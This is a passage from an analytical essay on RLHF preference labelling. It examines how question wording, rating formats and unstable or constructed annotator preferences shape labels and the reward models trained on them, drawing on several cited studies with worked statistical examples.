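Labels given to teach the system can also go out of date. An annotator might choose a blunt reply over a better one to teach a model not to flatter users. The blunt reply will still be the worse one a year later, but by then the developer may have a new model that doesn't flatter anyone, and training it on the old label could make it rude.

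## Whether the wording of the question changes the label

A developer might word the question carefully in the hope of controlling whether annotators report, express, predict or teach. "Which response is better?" sounds like a question about the responses, "Which do you prefer?" sounds like one about the annotator, and "Which would most users prefer?" sounds like one about other people.

Researchers could test whether annotators treat these questions differently by randomly assigning annotators to several large groups, showing every group the same pairs of chatbot responses, and asking each group a different question. Nobody seems to have published a large experiment of this kind. Developers could easily run one while collecting labels, but outsiders might never hear of it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, read OpenAI's public reports and product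 documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to evaluate their systems meaningfully. The published evidence comes mostly from related tasks.

### Three questions about a delivery van

The closest experiment used paths through a simple computer game instead of chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid of streets. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock subtracts one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. After learning these rules, participants compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, that began in the same place.

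There are two natural ways to compare such paths. The partial return of a path is the number of points that the van collects along it. Its regret is the number of points that the path throws away compared with the best possible driving:

regret = best total from the start − (points on the path + best total from where the path ends)

Suppose the van is five moves from its destination. Path A takes it three moves closer, for a score of −3. The next move loses a point and the last one earns 50, so the van can still finish with 46. Path B takes it three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin at the end, for a score of −2. The van is then eight moves away and can finish with 41 at best. Path B has the higher partial return but a regret of 5, compared with 0 for path A. A chatbot's response can have the same defect. For example, a warm reply might please the café owner today but leave him with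 a lease he can't afford.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked each participant one of three questions. One group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would draw attention to partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they hoped would draw attention to regret. Each group had nine people, and each person labelled 50 pairs.

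People's labels agreed with partial return 54.8% of the time when the question was neutral and 65.2% of the time when it asked about immediate outcomes, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference to agreement with regret, which was 68.7%, compared with 69.9% for the neutral question.

People who said which path they preferred were evidently looking ahead to the destination, so the question about decision-making could change little. In a related experiment, agreement with regret rose only to 75.4% even after researchers explained regret to participants at length and gave them practice with feedback. Similar training in partial return raised agreement with that measure from 53.7% to 75.5%, about twice the effect of rewording the question.

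Both of the new questions also replaced "prefer" with "better", but the labels clearly changed with only one of them. This suggests that the words "immediate outcomes" made the difference and that replacing "prefer" mattered little, perhaps because everyone had learned the same scoring rules. A participant who wanted the van to score well would have had no separate preference among paths for the word "prefer" to bring out.

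The main weakness is the number of people. The significance tests compare labels as if each were independent, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other. If n people give m labels each, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the labels contain about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 450 labels from nine people are worth about 76. A gap of ten percentage points between two groups of 76 would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

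The researchers also discarded data from 33 of their 60 recruits, who had either failed a test on the rules or chosen a path that ended at a sheep over one that didn't. They excluded 13 of the 22 people who saw the question about decision-making and 9 of the 18 who saw the one about immediate outcomes. Since the exclusions depended partly on the labels, the wording could have affected who remained in each group.

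To see whether the wording mattered for training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a reward function to each group's labels and worked out how a van would drive to maximise it. They counted the driving as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. Labels from both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the neutral question, as long as the fitting method assumed that people compared paths in the intended way.

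This result is hard to interpret for the decision-making question because its labels had barely changed. The researchers judged the difference from graphs without a significance test, and every training run used labels from the same nine people, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When the wording has an effect nobody intended

In the first version of the game, a good decision always led to a good position. A follow-up separated the two by adding tunnels. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, so a sensible gamble can leave it further from its destination. Regret depends only on the decision to enter, while a third measure, the change in expected return, also depends on where the van comes out. In a lottery, for example, the change in expected return is higher for a winning ticket than for a losing one, but the regret of buying either ticket is the same.

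Thirty people took part, ten for each question. Two of the questions were the same as before, and the new one was "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider where the van ended up. Neither the new question nor the one about decision-making moved the labels significantly towards its intended measure. Agreement with regret was lower for the decision-making question than for the neutral one (61.2% compared with 65.9%), though that difference could easily be chance.

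But adding "to start with" did make the labels fit regret significantly better, though this was unintended. Perhaps the phrase led people to imagine choosing a path before they knew where the tunnel would take them, which is how regret measures a choice. This explanation was devised after the result was known, and the result was one of several comparisons in a small experiment. Labels from this question also led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the neutral question, while the question about decision-making had mixed results.

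The researchers had chosen their original wordings carefully, by voting on a shortlist of their own suggestions. If "to start with" really had this effect, a developer has to try a question on annotators to learn how it will change the labels, because she can't work that out just by thinking about what the question means.

### Describing a dog and saying that it breaks a rule

A much larger experiment, *Judging facts, judging norms*, found a clear wording effect in yes/no judgments. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) recruited 3,373 people and invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for a block of flats, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, excluded any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

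For each rule, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments and collected 20 judgments of each item in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if the person marked at least one feature. In the normative version, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The rules mentioned only these features, so the two versions should have produced the same violations.

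The descriptive version produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to mark the feature as present when they were applying the rule.

The effect was much larger for meals than for comments. The two versions differed significantly for 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals that people had disagreed about most when describing them. Only 3.5% of comments showed a significant difference, no more than expected by chance when testing 2,000 items at the 5% level, but the average difference across all comments was clearly real.

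The difference may have arisen because people who had read the dress code judged "high skin exposure" by the standards of an office, while others were thinking of a night out. The researchers therefore told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as finding dogs that would not be out of place in small indoor spaces. Their descriptions still produced different results from direct judgments of the rule. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptions of meals and pets, but for comments it increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to about 10%.

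The researchers tested some other changes on part of the data and detected no effect. People gave similar verdicts whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it. Whether they gave the verdict before or after assessing the features also made no significant difference.

That last result helps to rule out the explanation that asking three questions produces more violations than asking one only because it allows more mistakes. Someone who wrongly marks each absent feature 10% of the time will mark at least one of three 27% of the time. But people who assessed the features before giving a verdict had the same opportunities to make mistakes, and they did not become noticeably harsher.

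Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave items the benefit of the doubt because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying that it breaks the pet code may get its owner into trouble. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, though the experiment did not measure how much people worried about doing harm.

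The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgments of whether each item broke the rule as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% noise to the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgments instead of descriptions improved accuracy by 5.5%, whereas switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%.

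This test favoured classifiers whose training labels came from the same question as the correct answers, so it can't show which question is better. It does show that a model can learn a wording effect from its labels.

It is unclear how far these results apply to preference labels, because a change in people's standards can cancel out when they compare two responses. Suppose annotators need more evidence to say that a response breaks a rule against insults than to say that it contains an insult. If they apply the stricter standard equally to both responses, they will still judge the same one more insulting. In the Bradley–Terry model, this resembles subtracting the same number from both scores, which leaves the probability of choosing either response unchanged. The wording would affect comparisons only if it changed the two scores by different amounts, for instance by making annotators care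 more about insults and less about spelling.

### "Like", "prefer" and marks out of five

A small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues used both "like" and "prefer" in questions about chatbot responses. In one example, the question was "How much do you like this answer?" in one version and "How much do you prefer this response?" in the other. Only 15 people took part, and the paper gives no separate result for this change in wording. The second question is also odd because it gives no alternative to compare the response with.

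The wording effect the paper reports comes from a different part of the survey, in which participants rated from 1 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer certain requests accurately. There were two pairs of requests, and the requests within each pair had the same meaning. In one pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but one mentioned a security researcher and the other came from someone studying penetration testing.

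The average ratings for the two requests differed by 17.7 points across the pairs, and the difference was significant for one pair. This is evidence that the wording of a prompt affects ratings, but it doesn't show whether the wording of the question does, because the question about harm stayed the same.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. An average shift of 17.7 points would require very large changes from those two people, or changes of just under 15 points from nearly everyone else.

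Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide better evidence on a related change, from scoring responses separately to choosing between them. They had 33 computer science students label 720 items, from the dataset that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic, in both ways. In one task, the students rated each response's quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two responses together and said which they preferred, if either, and by how much. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a different order.

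A student's choice matched the one implied by her own marks 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, she showed a preference in one task and none in the other. In the remaining 12%, she gave the higher mark to one response and chose the other. Two different students gave the same answer in the choice task 59% of the time. Changing the task therefore altered the answers about as often as changing the student did, although agreement corrected for chance was higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.40).

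The students also disagreed about different items in the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two students' answers to it were far apart, and found that the ambiguous items in the two tasks overlapped by only about 25%. A developer who discards ambiguous items will discard different ones depending on which task the annotators did.

The study can't show how much of this came from the change of task, because no student did the same task twice and some would presumably have changed their answers anyway. A five-point scale also hides small preferences, since a student who gives both responses a 4 may still like one slightly more. The wording also changed from "quality" to "preferred" when the task changed from separate marks to a choice.

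The task itself could plausibly matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) made a similar comparison with language models as the judges. When two responses were equally good but one was more assertive, the models tended to choose the assertive one when shown both together, but to give both the same score when judging them separately. A person who reads two responses side by side might likewise notice a difference in tone that she would ignore when reading one.

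### What a change in the labels can mean

Suppose a developer replaces "Which response do you prefer?" with "Which response is better?", and the share of annotators who choose the warm reply to the café plan falls from 60% to 45%. The new wording has changed the labels, but the developer doesn't yet know what kind of change it is.

The new question may have changed the criterion, which is the quality that annotators look for. Annotators may have compared how pleasant the replies were when asked which they preferred, and how useful the replies were when asked which was better. How much the wording affects the criterion depends on the annotation guidelines. Wang and colleagues defined "better" partly as a lead of one or two points in overall helpfulness, so annotators who followed their guidelines should have given much the same labels if asked "Which is more helpful?" In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025),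 by contrast, annotators had to ignore safety and morality when they rated helpfulness, so they could rate clear instructions for a burglary as very helpful and still think a refusal was better.

Annotators can also apply different criteria to the same wording, because they may understand "helpful" differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, each may apply her own understanding consistently, so checking whether annotators repeat their answers won't reveal the difference.

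A second possibility is that the wording changed the annotators' standpoint, meaning whose view they were trying to give. They might have consulted their own taste when the question said "prefer" but thought about what the developers wanted when it said "better". Balagopalan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Röttger and colleagues compared instructions that let annotators use their own idea of hate speech with instructions that held them to detailed guidelines, and found that the labels differed. But detailed guidelines also change the criterion, since they specify what to look for as well as whose view to take.

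The wording may also change what the annotator is doing when she gives a label. People who judged that a dog broke the pet code used the same three features as people who described the dog, but they were making something like an accusation. Likewise, an annotator who expresses approval when asked which reply she prefers might make a claim about the replies when asked which is better.

Finally, the wording of the question may have changed only the annotators' response style, meaning habits such as pressing the left-hand button, avoiding the ends of a scale or skimming. For example, "Which is better?" may sound like a test and make annotators read more carefully.

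A simple model shows how a change of criterion and a change of style can look the same. Suppose that responses differ only in accuracy and warmth, and that

log-odds of choosing A = a × (A's lead in accuracy) + w × (A's lead in warmth)

where a lead is 1 if A is ahead and −1 if it is behind. With the original question, the weights are a = 2 and w = 1. If A is the more accurate response and B the warmer one, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, and 73% of annotators choose A. Now suppose that a new question makes annotators so careless that both weights halve. Alternatively, suppose it makes them care less about accuracy, so that a falls to 1.5 and w stays at 1. Either way the log-odds fall to 0.5.

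| | A is more accurate, B is warmer | A is more accurate and warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 73% choose A | 95% choose A |
| New question makes annotators careless | 62% | 82% |
| New question makes accuracy matter less | 62% | 92% |

Both explanations predict the same labels for the pair in which one response is more accurate and the other is warmer. The developer can tell the explanations apart only by including pairs in which one response is both more accurate and warmer, because careless annotators choose the worse response more often even on those pairs.

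These extra pairs don't help distinguish a change of criterion from a change of standpoint. Annotators who care about accuracy as much as ever, but think most users care about it less, would produce the same bottom row when predicting users' choices.

Whether the wording changes a label from a report to an expression or a prediction is even harder to detect, because sincerely reporting a preference and expressing it lead to the same label. But researchers could identify predictions by giving annotators new information and letting them change their answers. An annotator who learns that 70% of users chose the blunt reply has a good reason to change a prediction about users, but not a statement of her own preference. The test is imperfect because some people will change their stated preference just to go along with the majority.

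The new wording may affect many annotators even if it leaves the totals unchanged. If 20% of them would switch from A to B and another 20% from B to A, the share choosing A stays the same, and researchers who ask each question to a different group will see no effect. The labels might also stay the same because annotators ignore the question. Someone who has decided to teach the assistant not to flatter people may choose the blunt reply whichever question she reads.

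### An experiment that would separate criterion from standpoint

A better experiment would vary the criterion and the standpoint independently, which takes four questions. The percentages below are invented. Each is the share of a group that chooses the warm reply to the café plan.

| | Own standpoint | Users' standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | "Which reply do you find more pleasant to read?" 70% | "Which reply would most users find more pleasant to read?" 80% |
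| Usefulness | "Which reply do you think is more useful for the decision?" 40% | "Which reply would most users think is more useful for the decision?" 50% |

In this example, asking about usefulness instead of pleasantness lowers the share by 30 points from either standpoint, and asking about most users instead of oneself raises it by 10 points for either criterion. Researchers who compared only the top left question with the bottom right one would find a fall of 20 points. They could not tell that changing the criterion had lowered the share by 30 points while changing the standpoint had raised it by 10.

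Researchers who ask all four questions can also see whether the effects depend on each other. If the bottom right figure were 40% instead of 50%, the standpoint would matter for pleasantness but not for usefulness. This could happen if people think others enjoy praise more than they do, but judge usefulness the same from either standpoint.

Each annotator should see only one of the four questions. Someone who answered all four about the same pair would notice what had changed, and might vary her answers because she thought the researchers expected it. Everything else should stay the same, including the scale and the option to declare a tie. The researchers should choose pairs in which the criteria conflict, as in the café example, since all four questions will get the same label if one reply is plainly both nicer and more useful. A few pairs with one plainly better reply are still worth including,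 to check whether annotators are being careless.

Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual 5% level, researchers need about 390 independent labels for each question. If each annotator labels 50 pairs, and her labels have the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, they need about 46 people per question, or 184 in all. Detecting whether a 10-point effect of standpoint disappears when the criterion changes would take about twice as many. Wang and colleagues used many times more annotators for a single dataset. The number of pairs also matters, because a result from 50 pairs might not hold for other kinds of prompt.

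The researchers could then add groups that answered the questions developers use, such as "Which response is better?" and "Which response do you prefer?" If the labels for "better" closely matched the labels from the group asked for their own view of usefulness across many kinds of prompt, this would be good evidence that annotators understood the word that way. If the labels fell between those of the four groups, the researchers would still have to find out whether each annotator was weighing several things at once or different annotators were answering different questions.

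## Whether annotators have a stable attitude to report or express

Even a carefully worded question can't reveal a preference that the annotator doesn't have. If Ana likes the two birthday poems equally but has to choose one, "I prefer the tender poem" is false, and her click doesn't express a preference either. The self-report and expression readings both require her to have a preference by the time she answers.

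An annotator can report a preference that she formed only while reading the responses. Nobody can prefer one of two poems before reading them, but a reader who then prefers one can truthfully say so, just as someone can truthfully say she likes a cheese at the first bite. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared chatbot responses whose text stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They went back to the prompt or a response in 54% of trials, and annotators tended to agree less when their reading paths were longer. They were apparently making up their minds as they read.

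A preference that depends on how the question is asked is more of a problem. Suppose Ana favours the tender poem only because the question mentioned feelings, and would otherwise have favoured the funny one. Her label may be a true report of what she preferred at that moment, but it is poor evidence of which poems she would like next week, which is what a developer wants to know.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

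In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question on different occasions gave answers that looked almost random. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people may choose one option over another but rate the rejected option higher. A constructed preference can be real when the person gives it, but a different question might have produced a different one.

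Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for both problems before they decide how to combine annotators' answers. They looked for signs of both in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with chatbots and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. These ratings aren't choices between two responses, and a rating of harm isn't obviously a preference.

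In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of these pairs (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then classified 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to exactly the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

| Type of response | Cases | One person's scores | Recommended treatment |
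|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
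| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use for training |

### Whether inconsistent scores show that a preference is missing

These counts don't show that most inconsistent scores are non-attitudes. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but a person could prefer a warm greeting to a stiff one. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. They also chose the cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

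Some of the scores may come from the same occasion. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same response twice. In a conversation about slavery, one person gave scores of 90 and 59 to the same reply to "Do you want to change the topic?". The two copies are more likely to have been on the screen together than to have come from separate exchanges. Several other examples include a score of 50, the middle of the slider, which may mean only that the person never moved it.

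The harm ratings provide a better test because they included three pairs of requests for much the same thing in different words. People's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was lower for the second request (65 compared with 80), so some people may have seen a real difference. But for a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart even though the averages were almost equal (48 and 49). Since these differences cancelled out across people, they look more like individual instability than a shared reaction to the wording.

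### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts the average rating by over 13 points. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

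inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if she had rated the same number of random requests

This ratio doesn't compare repeated answers to the same request, and a theme can contain both mild and dangerous requests. Suppose an annotator rates five requests about privacy 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous she thinks each is. If her ratings of random requests have the same variance, 800, her ratio is 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another annotator who gives all five a 90 has a ratio of 0, although the first annotator may have thought harder and have more settled views.

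The researchers found that people with low ratios gave higher harm ratings, and took this as evidence that inconsistency biases judgments towards permissiveness. But someone who treats every request on a sensitive theme as harmful will tend to have both a low ratio and a high average harm rating, so the measure may explain part of the result.

The reported effects also appear too large. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

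The figure of 18.6% is harder to trace. In an appendix, the researchers describe a simulation with groups of five annotators. The majority's verdict flipped for 17 requests when the groups came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. There were 150 requests, so removing inconsistent annotators flipped 11.3% of the verdicts. The two counts together make up 18.7% of the requests, which is probably the source of the reported figure. Some close verdicts would presumably flip even if the researchers removed a random half of the annotators.

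### How a weak preference can look inconsistent

A defender of current practice can reply that inconsistent answers often reveal a weak preference. In a random-utility model, a person's liking for each option fluctuates around a stable level, and she chooses whichever she likes more at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible.

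Such a person will often contradict herself. If she gives her usual answer with probability p, and her answers on two occasions are independent, the chance that they match is

P(match) = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.75, her answers match 62.5% of the time. If she had no preference and picked at random, p would be 0.5 and her answers would match 50% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence that she has no preference, because it is only a third more likely in that case (50%) than if she has this weak preference (37.5%).

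Ghafouri and colleagues object that a random-utility model treats two other cases in the same way. One is a non-attitude, where the annotator has no preference to reveal. The other is variation that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses. The second case is more serious because, like any bias that annotators share, it doesn't cancel out over many labels.

The task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was closer to preference labelling. Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), which is what the formula gives for people who stick to their usual answer 80% of the time. If they had first called a response "much better", they favoured it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) for "slightly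 better". An answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a mismatch, so the mismatches include people who had become undecided as well as people who switched to the other response.

If labels reflect preferences of different strengths, the stronger ones should be more stable, and in the retest they were. But the sample is too small to establish that the difference is real. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the 75 comparisons were independent, and they may not be, since they came from only ten people. The true rate for "slightly better" could plausibly be anywhere between 41% and 74%.

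Repeating items can also mislead a developer about individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. Suppose a developer repeats 20 comparisons and keeps only the annotators who give the same answer both times on at least 14. Someone who picks at random has about a 6% chance of passing, but someone who has real preferences and gives her usual answer 80% of the time has a nearly 50% chance of failing.

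A larger study found similar stability in moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people decide which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who had no view and picked at random would have been equally unstable on every choice.

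Keswani and colleagues also show why a changed answer is hard to interpret. Some people relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or have worked out which considerations mattered most to them. A developer should probably ignore the first kind of change but not the second, and can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

Answers can also fail to match when hardly any time has passed. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from the original PRISM study returned two years later, talked with four chatbots at a time, and both rated and ranked them. People ranked first the chatbot they had rated highest 68.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected what they wanted. People's general wishes may be more stable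 than their judgements of particular conversations, though it is also easy to agree with one's own words.

Averages can be steady even when individual labels are not. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses in which advertisements were placed in different ways. The overall preferences in two random halves of these judgments agreed closely (a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect). This is reassuring for a developer who needs only the average, but it doesn't show that any individual had a preference. Annotators without one might all lean towards the first response they read, for instance.

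A steady average can also depend on whether people read or hear the responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters who read responses from PRISM gave almost the same average scores as the original users, but raters who listened to the responses scored them about seven points higher.

### What people say they value and what they reward

An annotator with a stable preference could still be wrong about what it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for such mistakes in PRISM, using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. Before talking with the chatbots, participants had said how important attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. If people know what they value, those who said they cared more about factuality should have favored factual responses more in their ratings.

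The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They first used simple text features, such as the number of figures and names per 100 words for factuality, or the number of cautionary phrases for safety. They then tried weighted combinations of text features that predicted people's impressions of each attribute. Finally, they used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each chatbot was.

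| How the researchers measured an attribute | Extra rating points when a person valued it more |
|---|---|
| One simple feature of the text | 0.00 |
| A combination of text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinions of the chatbot | 0.85 |

Each figure is the extra bonus for an attribute, in points on the 100-point rating scale, when its importance to the person rises by one standard deviation. The figures are averages over seven attributes.

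The first result is weak evidence about self-knowledge because most of the simple features barely corresponded to what people perceived. For example, a response can be full of names and numbers without seeming factual. The last result suggests that people did reward the qualities they said they valued, though only slightly. This effect disappeared when the researchers matched people's stated priorities with the wrong attributes. But the measure applies to chatbots as a whole, so it can't show whether people recognised the quality in each response.

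People's stated priorities were less informative about the effect of length. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, a stronger association than for any other feature, although the survey hadn't asked about length. How people ranked the seven attributes did not predict how much length affected their ratings. But length raised ratings less among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, so they evidently had some insight into this preference when they described it in concrete terms.

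Longer responses also seemed more factual to people. An annotator who says she chose a response for being factual may be describing her impression accurately but overlooking what produced it. Her label, read as "I prefer A", is still true if she prefers A, even if she is wrong about why.

Chen and colleagues' results also show that a stable taste can easily look unstable. They estimated how strongly each person responded to features such as length, first from half of that person's conversations and then from the other half. The two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Yet when they fitted a statistical model to all the data, they found stable differences between people, especially in how they responded to length. They then simulated people with stable differences of that size, and the correlations were still no higher than about 0.04. People had a median of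 six conversations each, which was too few for the two estimates to agree even when tastes were stable.

### Which readings these results count against

Poor self-knowledge is a bigger problem for self-reports than for expressions, because only a self-report depends on the annotator being right about what she prefers. Chen and colleagues' study gives this worry only limited support, because its participants described what they valued in general, whereas a preference label concerns two responses the annotator has just read.

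Instability is a problem for both readings. If Ana prefers the tender poem on Monday and the funny one on Thursday, both of her labels may be true and sincere, but a developer can't infer much from them about what she will prefer on Friday. If she never had a preference, her labels neither report nor express one. The kidney choices, and more tentatively the three-day retest, suggest that many inconsistent labels come from weak preferences, since people changed their answers more often when the options were close. Non-attitudes are probably most common when annotators have to choose between responses they would call equal.

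Despite both problems, labels could still be reports about the responses. A radiologist who reads the same scan differently on two days is still reporting what she believes about the patient, though at least one of her reports is wrong. The same is true of an annotator who changes her mind about which of two responses is more accurate. Her inconsistency makes her less reliable, and taking the majority label from several annotators may correct for it. The person who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 may have lacked a settled view of how dangerous they were, which is different from lacking a preference.

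Some judgments about responses seem stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and gave much the same rating when they saw the pair again after a delay, in the opposite order. They agreed far less with one another, at least about similarity in meaning (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33), so each may have been consistently applying their own idea of similarity.

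A label can also be a prediction despite both problems. An annotator's forecast of what users will choose is still a forecast if it changes from day to day. She may also predict users well but misjudge herself, if she has watched many of them choose praise over candour and assumes that she is an exception.

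## What the reward model learns under each reading

If 70% of annotators choose the warm reply to the café plan, the score gap is 0.85 under every reading, but what it measures depends on how the annotators produced their labels.

### Three ways to reach the same percentage

On the belief reading, an annotator forms an impression of how much better one reply is than the other. Her impression combines the real difference in quality with an error, and she chooses A if the result favours A. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions under which this process leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed value. Each annotator adds a bias of her own to each value and picks the response with the higher total. The differences between her two biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly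 heavy tails. In that case

score gap = (value of A − value of B) / s

where s measures how widely those differences vary (Sun and colleagues set it to 1). If A is 2 points better and s is 2, the gap is 1 and 73% of annotators choose A. If training makes annotators more careful and halves s, the gap is 2 and 88% choose A, though neither reply has changed. The gap therefore shows how easily annotators can see the difference in quality, which isn't the same as how large the difference is.

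The algebra also works on the attitude reading, but the "bias" is then the annotator's own taste, including any day-to-day fluctuation in it, rather than a mistake. If 70% of labels favour A, seven people in ten may always like A more, or everyone may like A slightly more and choose it seven times in ten. The gap between A and B depends on how attitudes vary across people and how steady they are.

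On the prediction reading, an annotator estimates how many other people would choose A, and picks A if her estimate is above half. If 70% of annotators pick A, then 70% think that a majority would choose it. A slim majority that is well known could produce the same 70% as a large one that is easy to overlook, so the gap between the rewards the model learns for A and B reflects how evident the majority is.

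| Reading | The annotator chooses A if | What could widen A's lead without changing either reply |
|---|---|---|
| Report about the response | she believes A is better | Annotators become better judges |
| Self-report or expression | she favours A | People who like B come round to A |
| Prediction | she expects most others to choose A | Someone publishes a poll that shows A ahead |

Even a developer who knows that the labels express attitudes can't recover the strength of those attitudes from the reward gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. The gap is zero in both cases, although either response would leave half of the second population unhappy and nobody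 in the first would mind which one the model gave. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell such populations apart.

A minority with a lot at stake can lose out in this way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 points. But if users choose the response that benefits them more, the response that mentions the grant scores 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't, and training will discourage the chatbot from mentioning it.

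### One model trained on three questions

The readings matter most when they rank the responses differently. Suppose a developer asks three groups about the café replies, and 40% choose the warm reply when asked which is better, 55% when asked which they prefer, and 80% when asked which most users prefer. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible if people see the merit of blunt advice, somewhat prefer encouragement themselves, and think others want it even more than they do.

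The last column of the table shows what could happen when the developer uses the scores to train a language model that initially gives each reply half the time. In the standard idealised account, which Halpern and colleagues set out, training changes the odds of giving A as follows:

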